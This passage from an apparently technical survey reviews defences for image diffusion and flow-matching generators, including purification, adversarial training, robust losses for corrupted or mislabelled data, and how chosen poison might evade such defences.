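where $u$ is a random offset whose length lies in a fixed range. The targets form a ring around the incoming picture, and Nguyen and colleagues call this step ring proximity correction. The weight $w$ shrinks as the noise falls. The sampler also adds a little fresh noise along the way.

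This correction also brings back the attack $d$, so NADD stops correcting once the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6, and the denoiser finishes alone. Without this stop, robust accuracy was close to zero. The noise level at which correction stops therefore seems at least as important as the peak noise level, although raising the peak to 16 also helped.

The table compares defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same classifier architecture:

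| Defence | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained classifier | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight passes | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |

NADD is the best purifier here, but defences should be judged by their results against the stronger attack, where adversarial training still leads by 63.4% to 59.5%.

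On ImageNet, NADD reached 44.2% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained classifier. This lead may disappear under a stronger attack, because NADD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. NADD has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.1 seconds to purify an ImageNet image, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure and 47 for Lee and Kim's purifier.

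Nguyen and colleagues say that NADD doesn't rely on hiding useful gradients from the attacker, but they suggest that stronger noise helps by misleading attacks that depend on the diffusion model's estimates, which sounds like hiding gradients. A test with known random draws would help settle this. They leave attacks tailored to NADD to future work. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which fine-tunes its purifier, reports 36.9% as the best ImageNet result in its own comparison, so even recent purifiers fail on most attacked ImageNet pictures.

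### A flow-matching purifier for video

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply flow matching to attacked videos in *FMVP*. They worry that a model trained to turn an attacked video directly into a clean one will mostly copy its input, because the two are nearly identical. FMVP therefore replaces randomly chosen values in the video with Gaussian noise and trains the network to restore the clean video. The path runs in a straight line from this partly masked video at $t=0$, instead of from pure noise, to the clean video at $t=1$.

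The mask deletes part of the attack and leaves the rest unchanged. If it covers half of the values, for example, the attack keeps about 71% of its L2 norm. The network must remove the remainder.

One version of FMVP trains on videos attacked with PGD. Another trains only on clean videos with noise in the masked places, so its training isn't tied to a particular attack. Tang and colleagues tested both on clips from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, two collections of human action videos, with a classifier called C3D. Robust accuracy here is the share of misclassified attacked videos that purification restores to the correct label, which differs from the definition used for CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the two datasets at 8/255. The first attack doesn't account for the purifier, while DiffHammer adapts to it.

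| Purifier | PGD | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, stochastic | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| DiffPure, DDIM | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| FlowPure | 79.0% | 14.0% |
| FMVP, trained on PGD | 87.5% | 22.0% |
| FMVP, trained on noise | 83.5% | 32.0% |

FlowPure uses flow matching without a mask and does only slightly better than DiffPure with DDIM, so flow matching alone seems to add little protection. FMVP's mask probably matters more, since adding it to plain flow matching in the ablation raised accuracy under DiffHammer from 14% to 24%. Tang and colleagues suggest that FMVP also makes gradients harder for the attacker to estimate, but they don't report testing it against an attacker who knows the mask and the noise.

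The method also adds a loss term that compares the frequencies of the predicted and correct velocities. With the mask, this term seems to raise accuracy from 24% to 32%. However, the row for the full method combines the best results of three separately trained models, so some of the gain may come from different training data. The term also gives high-frequency errors less weight, which makes it an odd way to suppress high-frequency attacks.

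FMVP reaches its best accuracy in 10 to 12 Euler steps. With 10 steps, it takes 1.4 seconds per video, compared with 3.6 seconds for DiffPure with DDIM and 35.9 seconds for the stochastic version of DiffPure.

The velocity at $t=0$ can also be used to detect attacks, because it tends to be larger for attacked videos. A randomly chosen video attacked with PGD had a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. For CW, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, the figure was 79%. Tang and colleagues don't report how well this detection works against an attacker who also tries to keep the velocity small.

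## Does adversarial training make a generator more robust?

Purification protects a classifier but leaves the generator unchanged. Adversarial training aims to make a model less sensitive to attacks by training it on inputs with worst-case changes. It is the standard defence for classifiers, but results for generators are fewer and harder to interpret. Some papers, such as *ADT* (2025), use "adversarial" for a different technique, tuning a diffusion model against a discriminator.

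Normalizing flows are older generators that map noise to data with an invertible network, so they can calculate how likely a picture is under the model. In an early study, *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019), Pope, Balaji and Feizi found that small changes could make two such models, Glow and RealNVP, give ordinary pictures a very low likelihood or unrelated pictures a high one. Adversarial training made the models considerably more robust. But the attacks targeted the likelihood score, so we can learn little from them about the pictures these models generate.

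### Why the correct answer moves

A classifier should give the same answer when someone changes its input slightly, so adversarial training can keep the original label as the target. Keeping the original target doesn't work for a network that predicts noise.

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of $x=0.6$ and the noise is $e=-0.4$. With mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the network receives $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. An attacker then adds 0.12, which makes the input 0.36. If the network still predicts noise of −0.4, the estimate of the clean value becomes $(0.36 + 0.24)/0.8 = 0.75$ instead of 0.6, so the attacker's change carries over into the image.

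To recover 0.6, the network has to treat the change as noise. For a change $d$, solving the mixture formula for the noise gives

$$\frac{(a_t x + s_t e + d) - a_t x}{s_t} = e + \frac{d}{s_t}$$

*Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses this shifted target. In the example, the correct prediction rises by $0.12/0.6 = 0.2$, from −0.4 to −0.2, and the estimate of the clean value returns to 0.6.

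The predicted noise must change for the predicted picture to stay the same. If a network predicts the clean picture directly, developers can therefore train it much like a classifier. For flow matching, the same calculation gives the target velocity $x - e - d/(1-t)$.

There is a simple formula for the effect of this training if $d$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ instead of a worst-case change. The network then learns to denoise pictures with total noise $\sqrt{s_t^2+\tau^2}$, although the time it receives corresponds to noise $s_t$. For the two data points −1 and +1, its estimate of the clean value from an input $y$ changes from

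$$\tanh\!\Big(\frac{a_t y}{s_t^2}\Big) \quad\text{to}\quad \tanh\!\Big(\frac{a_t y}{s_t^2+\tau^2}\Big)$$

At the boundary between the two data points, the new estimate's sensitivity is multiplied by $s_t^2/(s_t^2+\tau^2)$, which is one half when $\tau = s_t$. But more inputs now produce estimates between the two data points, a kind of blur that also resulted from capping the Lipschitz constant. Training on worst-case changes probably smooths the model in a similar way, though the effect has no formula this simple.

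### Preparing the model for its own errors

Wang and colleagues mainly address the sampler's own errors rather than attacks. The network trains on exact mixtures of images and noise, but during sampling it receives the result of the previous step, which contains errors from the imperfect network and the finite step size.

*FlowErase-OPD* dealt with this mismatch by training a model on states from its own sampling path, but generating those states takes extra computation. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the states reached during sampling have a distribution close to $q_t$, the distribution of exact mixtures. They then prepare the model for the worst distribution within a limited KL divergence:

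$$\min_\theta \sum_t \;\max_{\tilde q:\ \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\tilde q)\,\le\,\eta_0} L_t(\theta;\tilde q)$$

The paper proves that if this worst-case loss is at most $\eta_0$ at every step, and the starting distribution is equally accurate, then the distribution of finished pictures is also within $\eta_0$ of the data. With ordinary training, the corresponding bound grows with every step.

Next, they show that this problem is equivalent to noise prediction with some change $d$ added to each mixture and the target shifted accordingly. Since they don't know this particular $d$, they train on the worst change within a small radius, which is adversarial training. The algorithm works as follows:

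1. Draw a picture, a time and a noise array, and set $d=0$.
2. Calculate the loss $\|e_\theta(a_t x + s_t e + d,\,t) - e - d/s_t\|^2$ and its gradients with respect to both $d$ and the weights.
3. Move $d$ a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Return to step 2 with the same picture and noise, for three or five rounds in total.

PGD training usually calculates several gradients for the perturbation $d$ before each weight update. This method calculates the gradients for $d$ and the weights in one backward pass, so each update takes about as much compute as in non-adversarial training. For the same number of weight updates, PGD training took 2.6 times as long and didn't produce better images. With ten steps of DPM-Solver, a fast deterministic sampler, PGD training reached an FID of 7.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.05 for the single-pass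 method.

The changes are very small. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the first round uses $d=0$, so $d$ has length at most 0.4 in the fifth round. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, this is about 0.9/255 per value, far below the usual attack budget of 8/255. Even a perfect defence against changes this small might not withstand an ordinary attack.

### Better images in fewer steps

Wang and colleagues continued the training of existing diffusion models and measured FID on 50,000 generated images. They compared their method with further ordinary training and with ADM-IP, which adds random noise to the input but doesn't shift the target. The table shows FID on ImageNet at $64 \times 64$ pixels:

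| Training | Stochastic: 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | DDIM: 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.92 | 27.63 | 5.30 | 60.07 | 14.97 | 5.65 |
| Further ordinary training | 78.87 | 27.82 | 5.26 | 60.32 | 15.04 | 5.48 |
| ADM-IP | 67.12 | 22.60 | 3.83 | 76.51 | 18.05 | 6.94 |
| Adversarial training | 45.65 | 19.18 | 4.01 | 43.04 | 12.15 | 4.67 |

With five DPM-Solver steps, adversarial training lowered FID from 27.72 to 17.36. Further ordinary training barely helped, so the improvement doesn't come from training for longer.

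Sampling with fewer steps makes each step longer and its error larger, so a method that prepares the model for these errors should help most when there are few steps. The ImageNet results fit this, since with 200 DDIM steps adversarial training had almost no advantage over further ordinary training (FID 4.34 compared with 4.38). On CIFAR-10, though, it still lowered FID from 4.22 to 3.23.

ADM-IP improves results with the stochastic sampler but worsens them with DDIM. A likely reason is that its unshifted target trains the network to predict slightly too little noise. A deterministic sampler such as DDIM may then leave some of that noise in the image.

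The method needs careful tuning of $\alpha$. With ten stochastic steps on CIFAR-10, FID was 15.88 for $\alpha=0.1$, but 25.48 for $\alpha=0.05$ and 27.57 for $\alpha=0.5$. Further ordinary training gave 21.94, which is better than adversarial training with either of the last two values.

Wang and colleagues show that a model can learn to tolerate its own sampling errors. Their results measure image quality and not resistance to attack, even though the paper's title includes the phrase "better adversarial robustness". The appendices add more quality scores, longer sampling runs, and tests of classifiers trained on generated images, but no attacks. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* that Wang and colleagues don't demonstrate resilience to attacks.

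### The consistency-model version

Since a consistency model $f$ predicts the finished picture, the target doesn't have to shift. To get two neighbouring points whose predictions should match, the usual training method lets a diffusion model carry $x_t$ one step along the sampling path to an estimate $\hat x_{t+h}$. Because this step is inexact, Wang and colleagues add a worst-case change to its result:

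$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\eta} \big\|f(\hat x_{t+h}+d,\;t+h) - f(x_t,\,t)\big\|^2\Big]$$

This method was used to train a latent consistency model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was then tested on 30,000 captions. With eight sampling steps, FID fell from 12.62 to 10.68, while the CLIP score hardly changed (30.47 to 30.53).

The method offers even less reason than the diffusion version to expect resistance to attacks. It gives the changed input only to a slowly updated copy of the model, which supplies the target and receives no gradient. The network being trained always gets the unchanged point $x_t$, so it doesn't directly learn to withstand changes to its own input.

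### Making two predictions agree

Briglia and colleagues do test their models under attack. Their training loss has two parts:

$$\big\|e_\theta(x_t,t)-e\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_t\,\big\|e_\theta(x_t+s_t u,\;t) - \big(e_\theta(x_t,t)+u\big)\big\|^2$$

The first part is ordinary noise prediction. In the second, $u$ is a change measured in units of the noise, so the input moves by $s_t u$ and the prediction should move by $u$. This is the shifted target from above, with $d = s_t u$. But the second part compares two of the network's predictions with each other rather than with the true noise, so it directly encourages the network to respond smoothly to changes in its input.

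Briglia and colleagues call this rule equivariance, because the output moves with the input. They also tried invariance, the rule for classifiers, which requires the prediction to stay the same. On CIFAR-10, the invariant model had an FID of 356.9, so its pictures were practically useless.

The method has two versions. The random version draws $u$ uniformly within a limit. The adversarial version starts with a random change and takes one signed gradient step to alter the prediction as much as possible. The limit on the change to each input value is roughly $s_t^2 + 0.03$, so it is largest near pure noise and shrinks towards the data. At $s_t=0.5$, each value can move by about 0.28, roughly forty times the average change that Wang and colleagues allow on CIFAR-10.

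Adversarial training takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. The version with random perturbations is faster because it doesn't need a gradient to compute them. Neither version slows sampling.

### Noise in the training data

Briglia and colleagues first tested whether their models could learn from bad data. They added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training pictures, without telling the training algorithm which pictures were noisy or how strong the noise was. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, on a scale where the pixel values of CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives FID measured against clean pictures, for ordinary and adversarial (adv.) training:

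| Noise in the data | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: adv. | CelebA: ordinary | CelebA: adv. | LSUN Bedroom: ordinary | LSUN Bedroom: adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.20 | 28.68 | 3.49 | 19.83 | 9.90 | 57.13 |
| 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 | 54.90 | 14.54 | 53.81 | 44.07 |
| 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 | 96.03 | 16.53 | 95.85 | 44.27 |

An ordinary model learns to reproduce the noise, while the adversarially trained model mostly leaves it out. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet at $64 \times 64$ pixels, where FID fell from 97.6 to 83.8 with the weaker noise and from 129.4 to 80.3 with the stronger noise.

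On clean data, adversarial training raised FID about fourfold on CIFAR-10 and nearly sixfold on the other two datasets in the table. Briglia and colleagues call the increase slight, but it is large. They also observe that the images lose fine detail and background clutter.

On all three datasets, the adversarially trained model got a better FID when trained on noisy data than on clean data. This suggests that it removes fine detail whether or not the detail is noise, and that noise in the training data partly makes up for the loss. The result also fits the smoothing calculation above, since a model that treats small differences as noise can't always distinguish noise from real texture.

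The random version did much worse. On CIFAR-10 with the weaker noise, its FID was 79.21, higher than the 58.05 for ordinary training. With the stronger noise, it did better than ordinary training, with an FID of 68.04 compared with 102.68. Briglia and colleagues' claim that even the random version has an FID far below the baselines is true only for the stronger noise.

These tests use random noise, so they show robustness to corrupted data but don't test it against an attacker who chooses the corruption. Robust losses (covered in the next section) address the same problem without using worst-case inputs.

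The experiments by Briglia and colleagues are probably weak evidence that adversarial training allows faster sampling. With 300 steps instead of 1,000, their adversarially trained model had an FID of 37.89 on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary model had 224.38. The ordinary model's poor result probably comes from the way they shortened the sampling, because an ordinary diffusion model tested by Wang and colleagues reached 4.55 on CIFAR-10 with only 50 stochastic steps.

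### Attacks on the sampling steps

In the attack tests, the attacker knows the model's weights and can change the unfinished image during sampling. At each attacked step, the attacker can shift every value by up to the standard deviation of that step's noise, and chooses the change that most disturbs the next state. The simplest attack uses a single gradient step, while the strongest uses PGD and averages each gradient over five random draws.

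The table shows FID after attacks on some or all of the 1,000 sampling steps:

| Steps attacked | Ordinary: single step | Ordinary: PGD, averaged | Adversarially trained: single step | Adversarially trained: PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 49.8 | 57.6 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| 500 | 131.7 | 132.7 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| 750 | 190.4 | 196.0 | 90.7 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 | 243.4 | 248.6 | 127.7 | 132.6 |

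Adversarial training cuts the FID under attack by about half or slightly more. This is evidence of lower sensitivity, which the experiments of Wang and colleagues don't provide. Protection is still limited. Briglia and colleagues consider the images acceptable when the attack covers up to half of the steps, but say that generation fails for both models at three quarters.

Inception Scores, another measure of image quality, go up to about 8 in these results, which suggests that the dataset was CIFAR-10. If so, the adversarially trained model had an FID of 28.7 without an attack and 19.3 when a quarter of the steps were attacked. The attack would then have improved the pictures, perhaps by restoring some of the fine variation that adversarial training had removed. A low FID under attack is therefore not purely a sign of robustness here.

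The strongest attack did only slightly more damage to the ordinary model than a single gradient step did. Either one gradient step already finds nearly the worst change, or most of the damage comes from the size of the changes rather than their direction. Testing random changes of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations. The attacks also maximise damage only one sampling step ahead. An attacker who targets the finished picture might find changes that do less immediate damage but whose effects grow later.

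Briglia and colleagues present the attack as a way to analyse the model, not as a realistic threat. An attacker who can alter the sampler's state at hundreds of steps could simply replace the finished image.

### What about prompts, source images and backdoors?

Most of the attacks in earlier sections change the conditioning, which neither study does. For a prompt $c$, the classifier's rule applies again. If a typing error leaves the meaning intact, the correct noise prediction stays the same, so developers could minimise

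$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{c'}\big\|e_\theta(x_t,t,c')-e\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $c'$ ranges over altered prompts with the same meaning. The hardened text encoders in the third section use a similar idea, but change only the encoder. The closest evidence for a complete flow-matching model is the retraining of pi-0 in *RobustVLA*, which helped against disturbances that weren't optimised to fool the model.

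Source images are more difficult. An editing model should keep small details that belong to the picture, such as freckles or brushstrokes, and ignore small changes added to disrupt the edit. A shifted target treats both as noise if they are within the radius. Training the model this way might help it withstand a protective perturbation, leaving the owner's picture less protected, but the model would probably also lose some real detail. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder can also turn a faint pixel change into a latent change well outside the radius.

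The method may be more promising against backdoors in the starting noise. BadDiffusion's trigger works because the network predicts only part of the trigger as noise. The loss from Briglia and colleagues penalises this because it requires the prediction to move by the full change in the input. Near pure noise, their limit on this change is about 1 per value, which covers a trigger that shifts some values by 0.5. Further training with this loss might therefore weaken the backdoor even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. However, the changes used in training may never resemble the trigger closely enough, and neither study tested a model with a backdoor.

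## Can a generator learn well from corrupted images and labels?

Training data can be corrupted even without an attacker. Web pictures often have wrong labels, and some microscopes produce very noisy images. Briglia and colleagues' adversarial training left out much of the noise in such data but also removed real detail. The methods in this section change the loss, reduce the influence of suspicious examples, or correct for known noise.

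### Why a few bad examples matter so much

Squared error gives large mistakes a disproportionate influence. A residual (the difference between prediction and target) of 1 costs 1, and a residual of 10 costs 100. The pseudo-Huber loss grows more slowly:

$$H_\kappa(r) = \kappa^2\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{r^2}{\kappa^2}}-1\right)$$

The loss behaves like squared error for residuals well below $\kappa$ and grows roughly linearly above it. With $\kappa=1$, a residual of 1 gives a loss of 0.41 and a residual of 10 gives 9.05, which is about 22 times as large. Under squared error, it would be 100 times as large.

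Suppose a training set contains nine values of 1 and one outlier of 11. The constant prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, 2. Minimising pseudo-Huber loss with $\kappa=1$ instead gives a prediction of 1.11.

A robust loss can treat a legitimate minority of the data as outliers, whereas a flow-matching model needs to learn the mean velocity over all the data. Suppose 70% of the data are −1 and 30% are +1. At $t=0$, the correct velocity points towards the average, −0.4. Pseudo-Huber loss with a small $\kappa$ resembles absolute error, which has its minimum at the median, so every path would start towards −1 and the model would produce too few +1s.

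### Two earlier methods for diffusion models

Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, change $\kappa$ over diffusion time. With $t=0$ for noise, their schedule is

$$\kappa(t) = \kappa_0^{\,1-t}$$

For $\kappa_0=0.1$, this rises from 0.1 at the noise end to 1 at the data end. The loss is therefore least sensitive to outliers early in sampling, when the model determines the coarse content, and closer to squared error later, when it adds fine detail.

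They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven small sets of pictures, replacing 15%, 30% or 45% of each set with off-topic ones. At 45%, the scheduled loss kept the output closer to the clean pictures than squared error did on five of the seven sets. The average drop in similarity, measured with LPIPS, was 0.10 for the scheduled loss, 0.20 for squared error and 0.21 for a constant $\kappa=0.1$, so the schedule seems to matter more than the pseudo-Huber loss itself. On the other two sets, similarity barely dropped with squared error but dropped by 0.13 and 0.22 with the scheduled loss. These scores measure the change from training on clean pictures, so they don't show whether the new loss makes a clean-trained model worse.

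A year earlier, Dao, Ta and colleagues (2023), in *A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset*, used unbalanced optimal transport. Ordinary optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, and it must match everything, including outliers. The unbalanced version allows some of the data to stay unmatched, for a penalty:

$$\min_\pi \int \tau\, c(x,y)\,d\pi(x,y) + D(\pi_1\|\mu) + D(\pi_2\|\nu)$$

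Here $\pi$ is the amount moved from each $x$ to each $y$, and $c$ is the cost of moving it, scaled by $\tau$. The last two terms penalise differences between the amounts moved ($\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$) and the true distributions ($\mu$ and $\nu$).

With one source point, one target point of equal weight and KL penalties, the best plan matches a share $\exp(-\tau c/2)$ of the target. A nearby point with $\tau c=0.2$ is 90% matched, while an outlier with $\tau c=8$ is only 2% matched. If $\tau$ is too large, the same rule can discard rare but valid images.

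The method, RDUOT, builds on DDGAN, a diffusion model that uses discriminator training to generate images in a few large steps. RDUOT calculates the transport cost to the predicted clean image instead of to the next, slightly less noisy state, because added noise makes outliers look more like ordinary data. The network that compares real and generated samples still receives noisy states, because this lowered FID in tests. Dao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits from MNIST mixed in:

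| Digits in the training data | RDUOT: digits generated | RDUOT: FID | DDGAN: digits generated | DDGAN: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2% | 3.43 | 3.2% | 4.76 |
| 5% | 1.7% | 4.37 | 4.1% | 8.81 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.98 | 9.8% | 14.77 |

With 5% digits, two other methods based on optimal transport, UOTM and RobustGAN, had FIDs of 7.89 and 10.68. RDUOT also did better than DDGAN on clean data (2.95 versus 3.75), so part of its advantage comes from being a better generator. The advantage was smaller when the outliers resembled the data. When the outliers in a set of faces were upside-down faces, FID was 5.99 for RDUOT and 6.48 for DDGAN.

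### Flow matching with a corrupted minority

Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour (2026), in *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise*, assume that most training examples are clean but nobody knows which ones. Suppose corruption changes a training picture from $x$ to $x+d$. On the straight path from noise, the state moves by $td$ and the target velocity by $d$, so the residual becomes

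$$\big[v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x-e)\big] + \big[v_\theta(x_t+td,t)-v_\theta(x_t,t)\big] - d$$

The first bracket is the ordinary residual. It is large for every picture near $t=0$, where the network can't yet predict the final picture. At later $t$ it shrinks for clean pictures, which makes corrupted ones easier to spot.

Their Temporal Residual Score (TRS) uses this difference:

1. Draw training times with density $2t$, so that late times are more common.
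2. Keep a running average $S_i$ of each picture's squared residual.
3. After the first quarter of training, multiply each picture's loss by a weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big((S_i-q)/\tau\big)}$$

where $q$ is by default the 70th percentile of all scores and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls. With $\tau=0.01$, a score 0.05 above $q$ gets a weight of less than 1%.

The CIFAR-10 tests corrupted 20% of the pictures, either with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) or by turning 15% of the pixels black or white. DeepGUM is an older robust-regression method, which Kurucu and colleagues adapted to flow matching. The table shows FID against clean pictures, with $\tau=0.001$ for TRS:

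| Training | Gaussian noise | Black and white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean data | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Ordinary | 73.17 | 64.73 |
| Huber loss | 67.02 | 58.46 |
| Absolute error | 24.56 | 15.82 |
| DeepGUM | 4.43 | 4.11 |
| TRS, uniform times | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| TRS | 2.94 | 3.61 |

TRS recovers almost all of the lost quality and adds less than 1% to the training time. Most of the gain seems to come from tracking each picture's residual over many updates, since DeepGUM also does this and performs nearly as well. Favouring late times adds little, and with $\tau=0.01$ it makes the result for black and white pixels worse (4.36 instead of 3.71).

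TRS is not guaranteed to separate clean from corrupted pictures. With $q$ at the 70th percentile, it gives 30% of pictures a weight below one half, even if every picture is clean. Kurucu and colleagues tested the late-time sampling on clean CIFAR-10 and found no harm (an FID of 2.62 instead of 2.67), but they left out the weights, so the full method's effect on clean data is unknown. They acknowledge that TRS may suppress rare valid pictures.

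### Wrong labels

A wrong label leaves the path and target velocity unchanged, but trains the velocity field of the wrong class. The second method from Kurucu and colleagues, the Comparative Conditional Score (CCS), therefore asks whether another label explains the picture better. It calculates

$$M_i = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \Big[\ell_i(\text{given label}) - \min_{\text{other labels}} \ell_i(\text{other})\Big]$$

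where $\ell_i$ is the squared residual, usually at $t=0.2$, 0.5 and 0.8. The weight is $1/(1+\exp(M_i/\tau))$. If a picture labelled "cat" has a loss of 0.30 as a cat and 0.27 as a dog, $M_i$ is 0.03, and with $\tau=0.01$ its weight is about 5%.

This method provably gives correctly labelled pictures negative scores and mislabelled ones positive scores if, at each tested time, the correct label has a lower loss than every other label by at least some margin. The proof doesn't show that a model trained on wrong labels will meet this condition.

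With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, ordinary training raised the average FID within each class from 11.42 to 33.10. CCS lowered it to 16.90, while an adaptation of DivideMix, an established method for noisy labels, lowered it only to 31.20. But CCS also raised FID over all classes from 3.19 to 4.79, so the images matched their labels better but were somewhat worse overall. $\tau$ is also hard to choose, because the better value depends on the error rate, which users of real data don't usually know. At 40% wrong labels, $\tau=0.001$ was much better than 0.01, but at 20%, 0.01 was better.

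CCS also helped with natural errors. On about 66,000 web pictures from 50 classes, a classifier trained on the generated images reached 54.1% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with 34.6% after ordinary training. CCS added about 7% to the training time on CIFAR-10 and 44% to 48% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many labels to compare.

The label tests also give some evidence that robust losses can worsen image quality. With clean images but 20% wrong labels, training with absolute error raised the overall FID from 3.20 to 6.02. Huber loss left it at 3.13, probably because its threshold was so high that few residuals exceeded it.

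### When every picture is noisy

Giving bad examples less weight doesn't help if the whole dataset is noisy. In *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching*, Urbański, della Maggiora and Yakimovich (2026) instead use information about the noise. They assume that each training image is $y=x+n$, where $x$ is the clean image and $n$ is Gaussian noise whose covariance is known or can be estimated.

For equally strong, independent noise on every pixel, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the training loss doesn't change at all. The model learns to generate noisy pictures, and a correction during sampling removes the noise. If $y_t$ is the current state and $v$ the learned velocity, the estimated clean picture is

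$$\hat x = y_t + (1-t)v + t\sigma^2\,\frac{t v-y_t}{1-t}$$

The first two terms estimate the noisy picture at the end of the path. The fraction is the gradient of the log density of noisy states. It points toward more likely states and indicates how much noise to subtract. Dividing by $1-t$ amplifies errors near the end, so the sampler stops at $t=0.95$ or 0.98 and jumps straight to $\hat x$.

When noise is correlated between pixels or depends on the image, a second network learns the correction. Training adds more noise with the same covariance to each state, and the network learns to predict the added noise.

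If the velocity is exact, the formula for $\hat x$ gives the exact average of the clean pictures consistent with $y_t$. These averages vary less than real pictures. With noise of 0.2 and $t=0.95$, Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 gives outputs with a standard deviation of 0.98, but data with a standard deviation of 0.1, as fine detail might have, gives only 0.044. Even a perfect network would therefore lose fine detail. The only evidence Urbański and colleagues give for a match to the clean distribution is FID.

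They compared the method with published results for Ambient Diffusion, a diffusion method that also knows the noise level. The table shows FID on CelebA-HQ, with pixel values from −1 to 1:

| Noise | Plain flow matching | Ambient Diffusion | Noise-robust flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.93 | 2.40 | 4.93 |
| 0.05 | 40.09 | 5.50 | 7.15 |
| 0.1 | 62.81 | 9.38 | 9.88 |
| 0.2 | 108.32 | 12.97 | 10.09 |

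The correction disappears when there is no noise, so it does no harm on clean data. Ambient Diffusion's lead at low noise seems to come mainly from a better underlying generator.

On CIFAR-10, the method beat NR-GAN, a robust GAN, in all ten noise settings. With fixed Gaussian noise of 0.2, for example, its FID was 17.4, compared with 26.7 for NR-GAN. However, NR-GAN wasn't told the true noise model. On bedroom photographs with noise that depended on the picture, NR-GAN did far better, with FIDs of 11.6 compared with 28.4, and 15.0 compared with 51.1.

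Researchers can sometimes estimate the noise level from the images themselves. Urbański and colleagues did this for simulated electron-microscope images, using the image corners, which they assumed were empty. They warn that a wrong or changing noise model could make the method much less reliable. Each trained model also handles only one type of noise.

### Random corruption and chosen poison

An attacker who knows the defence can choose examples that it will trust. TRS looks for large residuals, but poison can have very small ones. Suppose an attacker adds many copies of one picture $x^*$ with a rare trigger word as the label. Once the network has learned this, the target velocity is

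$$x^*-e = \frac{x^*-x_t}{1-t}$$

which it can calculate exactly from $x_t$, so the residual is zero. TRS would give the poison nearly full weight while reducing the weight of unusual clean pictures. If 10% of the examples are poisoned and TRS ignores the 30% with the highest scores, the poison's share rises to about 14%. Kurucu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that corrupted examples may keep high weights if they are easy to fit.

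Label errors chosen by an attacker can also defeat CCS at a lower rate than random errors. CCS worked well when 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were random, because the correct label was still by far the most common for every class. But if an attacker swaps the labels of 60% of the cats and 60% of the dogs, most dogs are labeled "cat" even though only 12% of all labels are wrong. The model would then fit dog images better with the label "cat", and CCS would suppress the correct labels.

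The two-dimensional tests by Kurucu and colleagues show a milder version of this problem. Each row has 40% wrong labels, and the numbers are average distances between the generated and correct points of each class:

| Which labels are wrong | Ordinary training | CCS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 1.42 | 0.19 | 87% |
| Each replaced by a neighbouring class | 1.44 | 0.83 | 42% |
| Mostly those near class boundaries | 1.18 | 0.98 | 17% |

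CCS helps less as the errors become more structured, even though nobody designed them to defeat it.

Faint poison poses a different problem, because a perturbation like Nightshade's would probably change the residual far less than Gaussian noise of 0.3 does. That noise is about 77/255, roughly ten times the usual attack budget of 8/255. Noise-robust flow matching doesn't address such poison either, because an optimised perturbation isn't Gaussian noise with a known covariance.

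None of these four papers tests its method against a poisoning attack. Khrapov and colleagues deliberately left out such tests because running them would look like an attempt to remove artists' protection. They also expect their loss to fail if an attacker has altered the entire dataset, as could happen when someone fine-tunes a model only on one artist's protected pictures.

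## Do unified training frameworks change a generator's vulnerability?

Most of the attacks described so far target one kind of generator. For example, AdvDM raises a diffusion model's noise-prediction loss, while FlowHijack retrains a flow-matching model's velocity field. Newer frameworks train diffusion, flow-matching and consistency models with a single objective, so one attack might work on all of them. There appear to be no published attacks on models trained this way, so the arguments for and against this possibility are mostly mathematical.

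### One objective for many steps or few

Sun, Jiang and Lin (2025), in *Unified Continuous Generative Models*, present a framework called UCGM. It allows different paths and prediction targets, but the straight path from the first section is enough to explain it. The network's velocity gives an estimate of the finished picture:

$$f_\theta(x_t,t) = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Training draws a photograph, a noise array and a time $t$. It then takes a second point on the same line, closer to the photograph, at time

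$$s = 1-\lambda(1-t)$$

and minimises the difference between the two estimates,

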